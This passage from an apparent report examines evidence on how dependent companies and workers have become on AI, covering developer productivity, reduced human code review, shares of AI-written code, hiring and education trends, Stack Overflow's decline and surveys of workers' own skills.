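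The value of AI to the company is enough to explain the heavy use without lock-in. By He and colleagues' preferred estimate, AI raised a typical developer's output by 46% at the level of use reached in April 2026. By then, spending on the main AI tool had reached $856 per developer a month. If a developer costs $10,000 a month and pull requests are a fair measure of her work, the extra output is worth $4,600 a month. The company would then keep the tool at several times its price, even if its developers could still program as well as ever without it.

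That estimate is uncertain because developers chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it, and because two other methods gave smaller effects. Conditions at the company were also unusually favourable, with no limits on AI spending and many new projects. AI brought no clear gain in the company's older code. The available measures showed no drop in quality. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes, and AI-written changes were no more likely than others to need another round of review. But these measures can miss faults that take months to appear.

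### How far other firms have automated review

Other evidence points in the same direction, though less clearly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. By the end of the period, at least 17% of pull requests carried traces of AI authorship. People reviewed these less often than other pull requests, typically by about 8 percentage points. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per thousand lines on every kind of change, including those with no sign of AI. At the company He and colleagues studied, by contrast, human review declined for all changes, and AI-written changes were about as likely as others to get a human review after adjusting for author, month and size.

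The software vendor Faros AI found that teams with high AI use merged 98% more pull requests and took 91% longer to review them, according to *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026). Faros sells tools that track such metrics, and teams that adopt AI quickly may differ from others in many ways.

Some firms have made the change a rule. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes the instructions that the company StrongDM gives its AI agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." Other developers in the same debate insist that a person should stay responsible for every change. He et al. mention that the online retailer Shopify calls effective AI use a basic expectation of every employee, and that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase dismissed engineers who did not adopt AI.

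A rule like Coinbase's produces adoption whether or not anyone has lost skill, and a new chief executive could repeal it in a day. The adoption would be harder to reverse if the engineers who left were the ones who preferred to work without AI, because the firm would have removed the people best able to teach the others to do so.

### What a share of AI-written code measures

AI companies report using AI for much of their own code. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Google's chief executive said in April 2025 that programmers had accepted AI suggestions in well over 30% of the company's new code. Both figures come from companies that sell AI for programming. They also measure different things, since accepting a suggested line delegates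 less than handing over a whole feature.

Even when measured accurately, the share of code that AI writes is weak evidence of how much programmers depend on it. Suppose a team writes 100,000 lines a year by hand. If the team keeps writing those lines and AI adds another 400,000, AI writes 80% of the code, but the programmers get as much practice as before. If AI instead replaces 80,000 of the original lines, its share is also 80%, but the programmers lose four fifths of their practice. To distinguish these cases, a company would have to report how much code its programmers still write themselves and how well they do it without AI.

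### Job advertisements, courses and exams

Employers have begun to include AI in their job requirements. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) cites the US National Association of Colleges and Employers, which found that 35% of entry-level vacancies required AI skills in 2026. It also cites the job site Indeed, where 45% of advertisements for data and analytics jobs mentioned AI in December 2025. Some of those jobs involve building AI systems, which is different from delegating one's own work to them. Employers may also be asking for AI skills in addition to traditional ones.

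Employers' requirements for traditional skills may even be rising. Research by Westby and colleagues, cited by Rost and Stephany, found that junior software vacancies became scarcer relative to senior ones after ChatGPT appeared, and that employers asked for more experience and problem-solving in the junior posts that remained. This is a problem for beginners, who need experience before anyone will hire them, but it doesn't suggest that employers have stopped valuing unaided skill.

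Students have adopted AI faster than universities have changed their courses. In a 2025 Higher Education Policy Institute survey of 1,041 British undergraduates, 88% said they had used generative AI for assessed work, up from 53% a year earlier. Ohio State University has announced that all its students, starting with the class of 2029, will learn to use AI in their own subject. A course makes AI harder to give up when it drops the manual method, or when its later parts are designed for students who have AI to do the earlier ones, but adding AI lessons does not by itself create dependence.

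Some institutions are protecting the manual method instead. The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants, a large professional body based in London, decided to stop offering most of its exams online from March 2026 because AI had made cheating too hard to prevent. A trainee at Ruth's firm who sat these exams would have to learn enough to pass without AI, however much the firm delegated. The accountants at AccComp had no such test. The exams work like the required minimum of learning in Acemoglu and colleagues' model, but only until the trainee qualifies, after which she may never practise doing the work without AI again.

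Enrolment could show whether people have stopped learning a skill because they expect AI to take it over, which Kulveit and colleagues describe as anticipatory disinvestment. The San Francisco Chronicle reported that computer science enrolment across the University of California fell by 3% in 2024 and 6% in 2025, after many years of growth. Students may have feared competition from AI, but they may also have been put off by layoffs at technology companies after 2022, and some moved to new AI degrees that teach much of the same material. After such a long period of growth, a fall of this size is far too small to leave nobody able to teach the subject.

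Apprenticeship numbers are just as hard to interpret. England stopped funding master's-level apprenticeships for most people aged 22 or over in January 2026, and many accountants had trained that way. If fewer people start accounting apprenticeships there this year, the loss of funding could explain the drop even if AI had no effect.

### Stack Overflow

Programmers used to build up a public stock of knowledge on Stack Overflow, a website founded in 2008. One programmer would ask a question, others would answer it, and anyone with the same problem could later find the exchange through a search engine. Users posted around 200,000 questions a month in the mid-2010s, but only a few thousand a month by the end of 2025.

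Activity on Stack Overflow was already declining before ChatGPT. Earlier users had answered many common questions, and newcomers complained that moderators closed theirs too readily. ChatGPT accelerated the decline. In *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (2024), del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs compared Stack Overflow with similar sites in Russia and China, where people had less access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, because ChatGPT was then bad at mathematics. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25% relative to those sites.

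When programmers ask a chatbot instead of posting a question publicly, nobody else can read the answer. This is the closest real counterpart to the models in which people stop adding to common knowledge. The public alternative gets worse while people aren't using it, just as the insects that once protected a farmer's crops die off while the farmer relies on pesticides. Somebody who gave up AI today would still find millions of old answers, which would help with an old programming language, but she might find almost nothing about a library released last year.

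The loss is less serious than the fall in questions suggests. Many of the missing questions would have been repeats that added little new information, and programmers have other sources, including official documentation and public discussions attached to the code. AI developers also depend on the site less than they once did, because a model can test its answer by running the program. Programming is therefore partly an exception to Cai's argument about data.

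The site still operates, and its business depends partly on licensing its old answers to AI companies. It also still surveys programmers every year, and in the 2026 survey, which He and colleagues cite, more than 70% of developers said they used AI every day. This is strong evidence of adoption, but it can't show how many of them would go back to asking each other if AI became worse or more expensive, or whether enough people would still be on the site to answer.

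### What workers say about their own skills

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week, and collected 936 examples of tasks they had done with it. People who trusted the AI more reported thinking less critically about the task, while those with more confidence in their own ability reported thinking more critically.

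The reliance effect would produce that pattern, because people who doubt their own ability would lean more on the AI. The same pattern would also appear if people reasonably checked the AI less on tasks it does well. The researchers asked about confidence and effort at one point in time and did not test anybody's skill.

Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. Some worried about losing the technical skills they needed to check Claude's work, and some said they now took questions to Claude that they would once have taken to a colleague. Yet most said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work. Because they work for a company that makes AI, they probably use it more skilfully than most people and may be more inclined to praise it. The models have improved a good deal since then, so the share they could delegate has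 probably risen.

People are poor judges of how AI affects their work. In METR's first trial, AI slowed the programmers down, but they believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. A person could misjudge her unaided skill just as badly, in either direction. She may feel slow without AI only because she is used to her speed with it, or feel as capable as ever because she has not tried the work alone for a year. AccComp's accountants did not know that a step existed, so they could not have reported losing it.

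Surveys could be more accurate if they asked about events instead of feelings. A survey might ask an accountant when she last reconciled an account without AI, how long it took, and what her office did the last time the system failed. Asking the same people each year would show whether they were working without AI less often. Researchers would still need to test them, for example by having accountants reconcile an account without AI, to find out whether their unaided work was getting worse.
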